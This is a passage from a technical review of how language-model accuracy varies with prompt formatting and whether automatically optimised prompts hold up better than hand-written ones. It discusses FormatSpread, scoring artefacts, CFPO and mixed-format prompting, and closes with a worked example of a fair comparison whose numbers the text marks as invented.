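where $S_i$ is the number of correct answers that format $i$ has given in $N_i$ tests, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess based on the original format's accuracy. A format with 15 correct answers out of 20 might draw 60% or 85%, so it still gets a chance to prove itself. One with 150 out of 200 will nearly always draw something close to 75%. This technique is called Thompson sampling.

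Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. With 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the formats came within four points, and ProTeGi's rule for choosing which prompt to test next came within 11.

### What FormatSpread found in 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, keeping the same one or five exemplars in every format. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest was 76, on LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5's median was 6.4. Larger models, more exemplars and training to follow instructions didn't remove the effect.

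Tiny changes could produce these differences. On a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Good formats were hard to predict. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and the other pairs of models agreed 56% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Improving a format step by step didn't look promising either. When the team made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the scores were randomly ordered.

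Sensitivity to formatting also makes comparisons between models less reliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format.

For most of these results, the team used probability ranking, which takes the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The model doesn't write a reply, so a script can't misread one. When the team instead had the models write answers and required an exact match, the spreads grew, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. In the worse formats, models often gave no valid answer. The scoring method could also change which format was better. In the stereotype example, exact matching gave 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

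### The spread on newer models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with newer models, using two exemplars per prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed multiple-choice questions in many ways. The change closest to pure formatting added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of a zero-shot prompt. The table shows average spreads in percentage points.

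| Model | Study | What changed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Seleznyov and colleagues | Capitals, separators, spacing, option style | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Seleznyov and colleagues | The same | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seleznyov and colleagues | The same | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seleznyov and colleagues | The same | 19.0 |
| GPT-5 | Romanou and colleagues | Characters around the prompt | 1.6 |
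| Claude Opus 4.5 | Romanou and colleagues | The same | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Romanou and colleagues | The same | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Romanou and colleagues | The same | 21.6 |

In both studies, the strongest models had spreads of a few points, and the small models had spreads several times larger. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. However, chance could account for much of an average spread of three points.

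Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones. This is true of the typos and broken words they tested, which produced ranges of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, but not of the characters around the prompt. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which isn't how most people would use it on hard questions.

GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread doesn't fit this pattern. Su and colleagues used some odd separators, including the question mark that gave the lowest score, and scored the replies with a standard evaluation program. Some of the drop may therefore come from answers the program failed to recognise.

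The newest models in these tests are Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models facts about a fictional world as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables, then asked questions about them. Recall was close to perfect in every layout until the text reached about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. It then differed between layouts, by as much as 48 points for one model at 128,000 tokens. The best layout for one model could be the worst for another. Turning a list into prose also changes its wording, so part of the difference may not be due to format. But the result suggests even recent models can be sensitive to layout when a task is near their limits.

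### Scores that depend on how the answer is read

A change of format can lower a model's score without making its answers any worse. The script that overlooked boxed answers on GSM8K similarly lowered scores. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring problems explain much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and scored the results both with the usual automatic rules and with a second model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers had the same meaning.

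On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The ranking of four open-weight models also became much more consistent across templates, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. (The paper also gives a 17-point range for Gemma-2-9B with the judge, but over 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

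The usual rule for these questions was probability ranking, so scripts misreading replies weren't the only problem. If a model is about to write "The correct option is B", the probability of "B" as its next word is weak evidence of its answer. A judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, the automatic rules could recognise equivalent expressions, and they ranked models about as consistently as the judge did.

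Hua and colleagues varied the wording as well as the format, which makes the small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge more impressive. The evidence is weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Their ranking there still depended considerably on the template.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, tested four models from 2024 with five templates and recorded the spread in both accuracy and the share of replies that the script could read. Both columns are in percentage points, averaged over seven tasks.

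| Model | Accuracy | Readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the template asked for JSON, Phi-4 put code-block markers before its answer in 85.3% of replies. The benchmark's script could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Many of the unparsed replies may have contained correct answers. But software that accepts only bare JSON would also reject them, so whether the low score is an artefact depends on how the model will be used.

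Mehta's spreads overstate how much formatting matters in general, because the templates also asked for different kinds of output. Replies were limited to 24 tokens, too few for the template that asked for reasoning before the answer.

Seleznyov and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used two scoring methods on the same models and kinds of format. Across eight small open-weight models, the standard deviation averaged 8.3 points when the models wrote their answers and the script required an exact match, and 3.3 points with probability ranking. Switching to probability ranking therefore removed more than half of the variation for these models.

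The two studies' results for probability ranking differ, even for the same model. Gemma-2-9B's standard deviation with this method was 28 points in one study and about 1.5 in the other, probably because Seleznyov and colleagues included two exemplars in the same format as the query, which showed the model how an answer should begin.

### What remains after better scoring

Model judges can also introduce variation. In Hua and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge with one judge and 0.5 with another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses under two equivalent judging prompts. One model chose the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and the other on seven. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that small changes in a judge's prompt can shift its agreement with the reference scores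 by one to five points. The judging in these two papers was harder than in Hua and colleagues' study, where the judge checked whether a reply matched a known answer and human annotators mostly agreed with it.

There is also evidence that a prompt's layout and wording affect a model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that changing the template typically moved the logits more than changing the question did. A shift in logits doesn't always change the answer, so this shows that the template affects the model but not how much it reduces accuracy.

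Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose one format gets questions 1 to 80 right out of 100, and another gets questions 21 to 100 right. Both score 80%, so the spread is zero, but 40 answers have changed between right and wrong. When people checked a sample of the replies in Hua and colleagues' study, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%.

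Romanou and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, more than a quarter of the variance in correctness came from the model answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. For most of the open-weight models, it was about half. These figures include the effects of typos and rewording as well as formatting. They are also upper limits, because the team ran each version only once and some answers would have changed on a second run.

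## Robustness of automatic prompts to formatting changes

No published study appears to have tested automatic and hand-written prompts on the same set of formats, whether comparing Auto-CoT with Manual-CoT, APE with human instructions, or GEPA or MIPRO with experts' prompts. Nobody can yet say which kind holds up better when the formatting changes. The survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026) credits optimisation with making prompts more robust, while Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, but neither claim is based on a test of formatting.

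Researchers have mostly studied things other than how formatting changes affect automatic prompts. Gao and colleagues named security and transfer between models in their summary of work on the robustness of optimised prompts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct comparisons under identical conditions as limited, even for accuracy.

Indirect evidence suggests that automatic prompts are not, by default, more robust to formatting changes than hand-written ones. Instructions that spell out the task may be more robust than vague ones, whether a person or a model writes them, and deliberately mixing formats has reduced variation in performance on several tasks.

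### What the searches select for

APE scores all its candidate instructions in one template, so its scores don't show which ones would stay accurate if the formatting changed.

| Instruction | Colons | Dashes | Capitals | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 70% | 74% | 76% | 70% |
| B | 81% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 79% |

If the template uses colons, APE selects A. A search that scored each candidate by its average or worst result across formats would select B, but it would need three times as many calls.

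Searching in one template also favours instructions that happen to suit that template. The accuracy of instruction $\rho$ in format $f$ can be split into three parts:

$$A(\rho,f)=\mu_\rho+\beta_f+\gamma_{\rho f}$$

Here $\mu_\rho$ is the instruction's general quality, $\beta_f$ is the format's effect on every instruction, and $\gamma_{\rho f}$ is how well this instruction suits this format. The search picks the instruction with the highest $\mu_\rho+\gamma_{\rho f}$. Suppose that across 50 candidates both parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the scores are exact. The winner would lead the average candidate by about 9.5 points, and half of that lead would come from $\gamma$. In an unrelated format, the winner would lose that half on average and still lead by about 4.8 points. A searched instruction could therefore lose more accuracy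 than an untested one when the format changes and still be more accurate.

People who try many phrasings in one template and keep the best one run the same risk. The size of that risk depends on how much the best format varies from prompt to prompt. *Beyond Prompt Content* tested seven prompts in 24 formats each and found that no format was best for all of them.

Later optimisers usually keep the layout fixed too. MIPROv2, for example, varies only the instructions and exemplars, as *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes. When Wan and colleagues compared instructions and exemplars, they used one template that put all of APE's and OPRO's instructions after the query, but they put ProTeGi's and PromptAgent's before it, as the original papers had done. Layout may therefore explain some of the differences between those two pairs of methods.

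Auto-CoT never scores a prompt, so it can't fit its exemplars to a template in this way or discard a set that works in only one format. On this reasoning, Auto-CoT and Manual-CoT should be about equally sensitive to formatting, because both normally show all their exemplars in one fixed layout. When Shum and colleagues call Automate-CoT robust, they mean that its accuracy hardly depends on which labelled questions it learns from, not that it withstands formatting changes.

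### Requirements that the score leaves out

The argument from objectives depends on the assumption that optimisation can damage whatever the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026) tested this assumption for output format in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* Their starting prompt for HotpotQA required a single JSON object and nothing else, with valid citations and an answer of at most 20 words. The model also had to write "UNANSWERABLE" if the context didn't contain enough information. They then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, another method based on written criticism, using only answer accuracy as the score.

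Accuracy rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. But the optimised prompts led the target model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write out reasoning before the JSON object. Replies were limited to 200 tokens, and 14% to 47% of them ended before any answer appeared. Under a rule Han and Kim set in advance, each of these replies also counted as a failure to cite sources and to keep the answer short.

When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every reply contained a readable answer and accuracy rose further, to between 54.9% and 63.9%. Replies to the optimised prompts then broke the rules on citations, length and abstention about as often as replies to the starting prompt, or slightly less often. They still often broke the formatting rule by putting reasoning before the JSON. With the starting prompt, 90% of replies had broken that rule, but mostly by adding code-block markers, which a program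 can easily strip.

Optimisation reduced compliance with only one unscored requirement, and violating it probably raised the score, since reasoning tends to help on questions that need several facts. Fragility to prompt formatting has no such obvious benefit, so there is no particular reason to expect a search to increase it beyond the selection effect above.

Han and Kim also ran searches in which any reply that broke a rule scored zero. With GEPA, the share of replies with strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy fell by 6 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt, because that prompt now scored too low to give the search much guidance. Adding a neglected property to the score can lead a search to improve it, but the result depends on how the property is scored.

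### Whether a searched prompt might be clearer

However, an automatic search that makes the instruction more explicit could also make the prompt more robust to formatting changes, even if the search does not score robustness. A vague prompt leaves the task and the answer format unclear, so small changes in layout may affect how the model interprets them.

The prompts that GEPA wrote for Nubank are the best example. Gupta and colleagues started with about 12 lines on how to check that the customer-service agent had verified a customer's address. GEPA's version was about 80 lines long. It specified which messages to ignore, listed the essential parts of an address, and gave four questions to answer in order, starting with whether the customer needed a new card.

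Gupta and colleagues gave both prompts to seven language models and measured how often the models agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was close to zero with the starter prompt and above 0.7 for most pairs of models with GEPA's prompt. A prompt that produces similar labels across models is plausibly less sensitive to a colon or a line break, but the experiment varied only the model, not the format. Kappa is also zero when one model gives every conversation the same label, so the low values for the starter prompt don't necessarily mean that the models interpreted it differently.

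Automatic search can also produce prompts that specify the answer format. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while manual prompt engineering raised it by 2.0 points. GEPA's prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and explained how to write multiple-choice answers, so some answers that had narrowly failed to match the reference now matched. In earlier studies, much of the variation in accuracy across prompt formats came from answers that a script couldn't read. Such instructions, which a person can also write, should reduce that part of the variation.

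APE has no similar tendency to produce clear prompts. When *BayesPO* reproduced APE, the instruction selected for the passive-voice task described the task correctly but then trailed off with "but it seems that my friend did not follow the", and it still scored 100%. Whether a searched prompt is clearer therefore depends on the method, and GEPA and APE are near opposite ends of the range.

### Label lists at Viator

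*Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues, 2025), a study from the travel company Viator, is the closest thing to a test of formatting. The team used four prompt optimisers to sort tours and activities into categories, such as "Canal Cruise" or "Food Tours". They wrote the list of categories in the starting prompt in three styles, with hyphens, numbers or letters. They kept the order the same and included an instruction to ignore a category's position in the list.

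The test products came from Rome, Amsterdam and Lisbon, with 14 to 23 categories for each city. GPT-4.1 generated the prompts and GPT-4o-mini sorted the products. Each search ran for ten rounds with ten candidate prompts per round. APE's results changed noticeably with the style of the list, especially when it was numbered or lettered. The results of OPRO, ProTeGi and a hybrid of APE and OPRO stayed largely the same.

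Choudhari and colleagues think the reason is whether the finished prompts defined each category. OPRO, ProTeGi and the hybrid had all added definitions, but APE's prompts had only the category names because APE reworded the starting prompt, which contained no definitions. This explanation fits the idea that more explicit prompts are less sensitive to formatting changes. If it is right, definitions written by hand would give the same protection.

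However, part of the contrast may be noise. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the F1 score was about 0.02 for APE and 0.04 for ProTeGi. Even with five runs per style, the difference between two styles would have a standard error of about 0.013 for APE and 0.025 for ProTeGi. A true effect of 0.03 would stand out with APE but could easily be missed with ProTeGi.

The experiment also measures something slightly different from format spread, because the team changed the format before each search began and each style led to a different finished prompt. Measuring the spread of a finished prompt would have required taking one prompt and changing only the format of its list. The test shows that automatic methods differ from one another, but it included no hand-written prompt to compare them with.

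### Shuffled prompts on an older model

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) applied the same changes to automatic and hand-written prompts. The automatic prompts came from AutoPrompt, which fills a prompt with trigger tokens. RoBERTa-large had to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ishibashi and colleagues shuffled the prompt's tokens ten times and averaged the accuracy.

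| Dataset | AutoPrompt, before and after (%) | Hand-written, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 68.3 → 54.2 | 95.1 → 92.7 |
| MNLI | 37.7 → 34.3 | 65.5 → 59.3 |

On CommitmentBank, the automatic prompts lost 14.1 points, while the hand-written prompt lost only 2.4. On MNLI, the hand-written prompt lost more points, but AutoPrompt's score had started close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

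The comparison is unfair. The AutoPrompt version had ten tokens to shuffle, while the hand-written template had just three, all punctuation marks. Shuffling the template therefore only swapped its separators, which is a change of format, whereas shuffling the ten trigger tokens changed the prompt's content. Ishibashi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the hand-written template with 200 labelled examples but did not change the model's weights for AutoPrompt. Some of the hand-written template's steadiness on CommitmentBank probably comes from that training.

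### Changing the query instead of the prompt

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared an APE instruction directly with a human one on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They kept each prompt fixed and altered the sentence that the model had to judge. If the model makes one prediction for the original sentence and $n$ for altered versions, its sensitivity to that sentence is

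$$s = 1-\frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

where $f_m$ is the number of times the most common prediction occurs. With nine altered versions, there are ten predictions. If eight of them are the same, the sensitivity is 0.2, and if all ten are the same, it is 0.

Because of cost, the team tested APE on only two tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether one text follows from another (RTE).

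| Task | Instruction | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Human | 82.4 | 0.183 |
| CoLA | APE | 82.2 | 0.196 |
| RTE | Human | 69.3 | 0.138 |
| RTE | APE | 75.1 | 0.160 |

APE's instructions were slightly more sensitive on both tasks, by 0.013 and 0.023. Lu and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of instruction have similar effects, which seems reasonable for differences this small on one model.

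Low sensitivity on this measure isn't always good. A model that labels every sentence acceptable has a sensitivity of 0, but changing a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, and then the prediction should change. For the main results, the team sampled each model's answers at random from its most likely tokens, so some predictions could have changed even if the sentence had stayed the same. When the team always used the most likely token instead, sensitivity was lower overall.

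The two CoLA prompts also differed in format. The human version used the field labels "SENTENCE", "QUESTION" and "ANSWER", while the APE version used "INSTRUCTION", "INPUT" and "OUTPUT". Either the format or the author of the instruction could therefore account for such a small difference in results.

In the same study, adding chains of thought to the prompt, as both Auto-CoT and Manual-CoT do, raised average sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270 across three models, while accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 72.9%. A model that writes several steps has more places to go wrong when a sentence changes. The effect may not be general, though. For code generation, *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports no consistent advantage with or without a chain of thought, and the outcome depended more on the kind of alteration.

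### Typos and paraphrases: PertBench

Shi and colleagues also changed the query. Their benchmark, PertBench, has nine kinds of alteration. Some are superficial, such as typos, stray characters and a meaningless user handle. Others, such as synonyms and paraphrases, change words or sentence structure but keep the meaning. GPT-3.5 wrote the altered texts to make a model fail, so they are harsher than accidental mistakes. Even so, stray characters often raised accuracy on classification, and the team left such harmless alterations out of the main tests.

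The automatic methods included APE and EvoPrompt, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate prompts. On six classification datasets with altered text, the hand-written instructions averaged 72.9% with GPT-3.5, while EvoPrompt's averaged about 50%. With GPT-4o-mini, APE's instructions averaged 33% on superficial alterations and 35% on the others.

Fragility is probably not the main reason these scores are so low. APE's instruction scored 11% on SST-2, where the model only has to label a film review positive or negative. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have been giving answers that didn't count. Shi and colleagues suggest that methods like APE, which infer the task from examples, may fail to list all the permitted answers. They published scores on both the original and the altered text for three datasets, again with GPT-4o-mini.

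| Dataset | Hand-written (%) | EvoPrompt (%) | PGO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (CR) | 86.3 → 83.0 | 84.5 → 82.6 | 86.8 → 83.5 |
| Five levels of sentiment (SST-5) | 41.5 → 41.6 | 2.3 → 3.7 | 44.5 → 42.5 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 63.3 → 59.2 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 65.3 → 61.1 |

EvoPrompt's instructions for SST-5 and TREC were useless even on unaltered text. The TREC instruction named the wrong categories, and EvoPrompt had found it with a much smaller model, Alpaca-7B. On the product reviews, where EvoPrompt's instruction worked, altering the text lowered its score by 1.9 points and the hand-written instruction's score by 3.3. EvoPrompt also scored higher than the hand-written instructions at simplifying and summarising altered texts. The paper's title greatly overstates these results.

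Shi and colleagues propose PGO, shown in the last column of the table, as a fix. It runs for five rounds, each with these steps:

1. Have a model alter a few input texts so that the current prompt does worse.
2. Have the model describe in words how the altered texts differ from the originals.
3. Give the model this description and ask for a prompt that copes better, then paraphrase the result.
4. Keep the prompt that scores highest on altered texts.

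PGO's prompts scored higher than the hand-written prompts on all three datasets, with and without alterations. But the alterations lowered their scores by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the hand-written prompts, which suggests that PGO's prompts were no more robust.

None of this evidence concerns the format of the prompt. A model can handle typos in a review badly and still give the same answer whether a colon or a dash comes before the review. Ajith and colleagues' finding that no source of instructions reduced sensitivity to the exemplars is also only indirect evidence about formatting.

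### Scoring a prompt by its worst version

The most direct way to get a robust prompt is to make robustness part of the score. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, did this for changes of wording. Their method, TARE, looks for the prompt whose worst paraphrase has the smallest loss:

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{p'\in B(p)}\ \mathcal{L}(p')$$

Here $B(p)$ is the set of prompts that mean the same as $p$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. TARE can't check every paraphrase, so it works with a few at a time. In the paper's example, the starting prompt describes "a helpful counting assistant" that counts objects. One paraphrase calls the assistant "supportive" and has it "tally" them. TARE scores several paraphrases and gives the worst one, with criticism of its failures, to the optimiser model, which suggests improvements to the original prompt. TARE then paraphrases each improved prompt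 and keeps the one whose worst paraphrase performs best.

With GPT-4o as the optimiser model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.2% on GSM8K using TARE's prompts, compared with 84.9% using TextGrad's. On a task that involves tracking swapped objects, it scored 90.0% with TARE and 86.3% with TextGrad. These scores are for the finished prompts as written. Wan, Fu and colleagues say that TARE also narrows the gap between a prompt and its worst paraphrase, but they don't report that gap in their main results.

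The same loop would work for formatting if the paraphrases were replaced with formats from a grammar like FormatSpread's. That would be easier to set up, because a program can generate equivalent formats without a language model and with no risk of changing the meaning.

### Searching for the format as well: CFPO

*Beyond Prompt Content* introduces CFPO, a method that searches for a prompt's wording, exemplars and format together. In each of its 20 rounds, GPT-4 first examines correct and wrong answers and revises parts of the prompt's content. CFPO then tries each promising version in up to eight formats. It picks four from its pool, favoring those with high scores or few tests so far, and GPT-4 generates the other four. One format GPT-4 generated puts two vertical bars between each field label and its text. CFPO keeps the best format for each version and records the results.

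The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. All three searches started from a single exemplar without an instruction.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (Manual-CoT, eight exemplars) | 38.2 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 85.8 |
| APE | 40.3 | 52.4 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| ProTeGi | 45.7 | 54.7 | 75.4 | 84.8 |
| CFPO | 53.2 | 63.4 | 80.7 | 89.2 |

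CFPO's lead comes partly from its content search. With the format fixed and only the content searched, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1%, already above ProTeGi. Adding a format search at the end raised this to 61.9%, and searching for both together gave 63.4%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the three scores were 77.7%, 79.3% and 80.7%. Including format in a joint search therefore added about five points for Llama 3.1 8B and three for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The benefit of searching for both together instead of adding format at the end is less certain, since the 1.4-point gain for Llama 3 8B Instruct is only about 19 of 1,319 problems.

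These gains say little about robustness, because CFPO looks for the content and format with the highest score together,

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{f}\ m(c,f)$$

where $m(c,f)$ is the score of content $c$ in format $f$. A search for a robust prompt would replace the second maximum with a minimum or an average. The team reports the best score and doesn't report the finished prompt's spread. If anything, a gain from the format search is a sign of fragility. A prompt that did equally well in every format would leave such a search nothing to find.

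CFPO is still useful when the prompt's final layout can be kept fixed. It helps less when another program inserts the prompt into its own template or someone later changes the spacing.

### Several formats at once

Another approach is to stop depending on a single format. Pecher (2023), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, counts 32 papers on reducing sensitivity to prompt format, treating paraphrases as format changes. Some select one good prompt, while others ask the same question with several prompts and take a majority vote or an average. Voting works equally well with automatic and hand-written prompts, but using five formats takes about five times as much computation per query.

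Mixture of Formats, the method that Ngweta and colleagues propose, puts the variety inside a single few-shot prompt. Each exemplar has its own format, as in this shortened example:

```
review: The soup was cold.
label: negative

REVIEW - The staff were kind.
LABEL - positive

Review || We waited an hour for a table.
Label || negative

review: The bread was fresh.
label:
```

The prompt also has the model rewrite each exemplar in another style. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on images in many styles makes a model less likely to link style to the answer.

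Ngweta and colleagues made ten ordinary prompts and ten mixed ones for each of 16 tasks, with five exemplars per prompt, and tested them on four models. They published the lowest and highest accuracy on six of the tasks for Llama 3 70B, and the spread is the difference between the two.

| Task | Ordinary prompts (%) | Spread (points) | Mixed formats (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 81.1–86.0 | 4.9 | 88.0–90.0 | 2.0 |
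| 317 | 13.9–22.9 | 9.0 | 71.2–79.5 | 8.3 |
| 1347 | 24.8–52.4 | 27.6 | 46.4–53.5 | 7.1 |
| 1612 | 62.4–83.9 | 21.5 | 78.7–85.1 | 6.4 |
| 1502 | 44.3–66.6 | 22.3 | 47.9–63.9 | 16.0 |
| 161 | 47.2–50.7 | 3.5 | 47.5–51.2 | 3.7 |

The average spread fell from 14.8 to 7.3 points, mostly because the worst formats improved. With task 317 excluded, accuracy rose by about ten points on average for the worst format and by less than one for the best. A remedy for fragility should raise the worst format's accuracy in this way, whereas CFPO aims to find the format that performs best.

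Task 317 needs a different explanation. Every format scored at most 22.9% with ordinary prompts and at least 71.2% with mixed ones. The instruction to rewrite the exemplars may have changed how the model understood the task or how it wrote its answers. The mixed prompts always included that instruction, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the mixed formats.

The average reduction probably also overstates the benefit of mixed formats somewhat. On this model, they did worse than ordinary ones on task 190, which isn't among the six. They also did worse on one task each with Llama 2 13B Chat and Falcon 11B, and Ngweta and colleagues don't know why. *Beyond Prompt Content* cites earlier work that instead advises keeping the format the same across exemplars.

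Ngweta and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary few-shot prompts and left combining it with chain-of-thought prompting and APE to future work. The method would be easy to add to Auto-CoT, because Auto-CoT's last step joins finished exemplars and could give each one a different layout. It would not help an APE instruction used on its own, because a zero-shot prompt has no exemplars to vary.

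## Running a fair comparison on your own task

An organisation can't learn from published results whether automatic or hand-written prompts will work better on its own task, because the answer depends on the task, the model and the quality of the hand-written prompt. If it has enough labelled examples, it can test both on that task.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A housing association receives repair requests by email and wants a model to mark each one as an emergency, urgent or routine. Staff have labelled 1,400 past requests. The requests come through several portals, which each lay out the text a little differently.

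### Splitting the examples

The association puts 100 requests in a working set, 300 in a validation set and 1,000 in a test set. The prompt writer and the search may both use the full text of the working set and take exemplars from it, but they get only scores from the validation set. Nobody uses the test set until both prompts are finished. Emails about the same leak all go into the same set, so that the test set doesn't include near-copies of requests used to develop the prompts.

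Leaking test items into prompt optimisation can decide the whole comparison. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimised a prompt for judging whether a statement is hearsay under US law. When the 64 test items were held back, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When the optimiser model received those items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%.

### Giving both sides the same chances

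The comparison should vary only the part of the prompt being tested. An APE instruction and a human one should be tested with the same exemplars, or with none. A comparison of Auto-CoT with Manual-CoT should change only the exemplars and keep the instruction fixed. The association only wants the best complete prompt, so each side may use an instruction and up to five exemplars.

The hand-written prompt should be good enough to use. Many studies start from less. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) began with a single sentence asking for the best move, and they say they weren't testing whether optimisation beats the strongest manual prompts. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with "You are a helpful assistant." The association instead asks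 its most experienced repairs coordinator to write the prompt. She spends ten hours on it and records the time. Her prompt explains, for instance, that a broken boiler is an emergency if there is a baby in the home.

Each side gets 40 trials, each of which runs one complete prompt on all 300 validation requests, for a total of 12,000 calls to the target model per side. APE's original comparison with human instructions did not require an equal number of trials. The search starts from the coordinator's first draft, and the association also tests that draft as a third prompt, in the same software, to see how much either side improved on it.

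Twelve thousand calls is a generous budget, but a very small one can run out before a search changes the prompt. Liu and colleagues limited six optimisers to 250 calls, and GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. Its first pass through the validation set can use several hundred calls. Their own method, BudgetAPO, tests the starting prompt on 16 items to see how much the scores vary, then compares all candidates on a fixed set of 10 to 30 items. With GPT-OSS-20B as the target model, BudgetAPO scored 64.9% after 100 calls, and GEPA needed 500 calls to match that.

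Results can also vary between searches. In the chess study, three runs of one optimiser on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A single run is enough to choose between two finished prompts, but it is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

### Why the winning validation score is too high

Suppose a search scores 50 candidates on 50 validation items, and every candidate has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score then has a standard error of

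$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}}\approx 0.065,\ \text{or 6.5 points}$$

If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner's score is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. That is 14.6 points under this normal approximation and 13.9 under an exact calculation. With 500 items, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the winner's score is about 4.6 points too high.

The candidates all answer the same items, which reduces the inflation. If the 50 items happen to be easy, every score rises together, and that doesn't help any candidate win. Only the luck that separates the candidates matters. Suppose that on a share $d$ of the items, one of two typical candidates is right and the other wrong. The winner's score is then too high by about

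$$c_m\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation items and $c_m$ is the average highest value among $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution (2.25 for 50 draws). Two candidates with 70% accuracy and independent errors disagree on 42% of items, which gives 14.6 points again. If the candidates are similar and disagree on only 14%, the inflation is about 8 points. When some candidates really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine and the inflation is smaller.

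The association's best hand-written version scored 81.0% on the validation set, and the best prompt from the search scored 84.3%. With 40 candidates ($c_m=2.16$), 300 items and 14% disagreement, the formula gives 3.3 points, so both scores are probably about three points too high.

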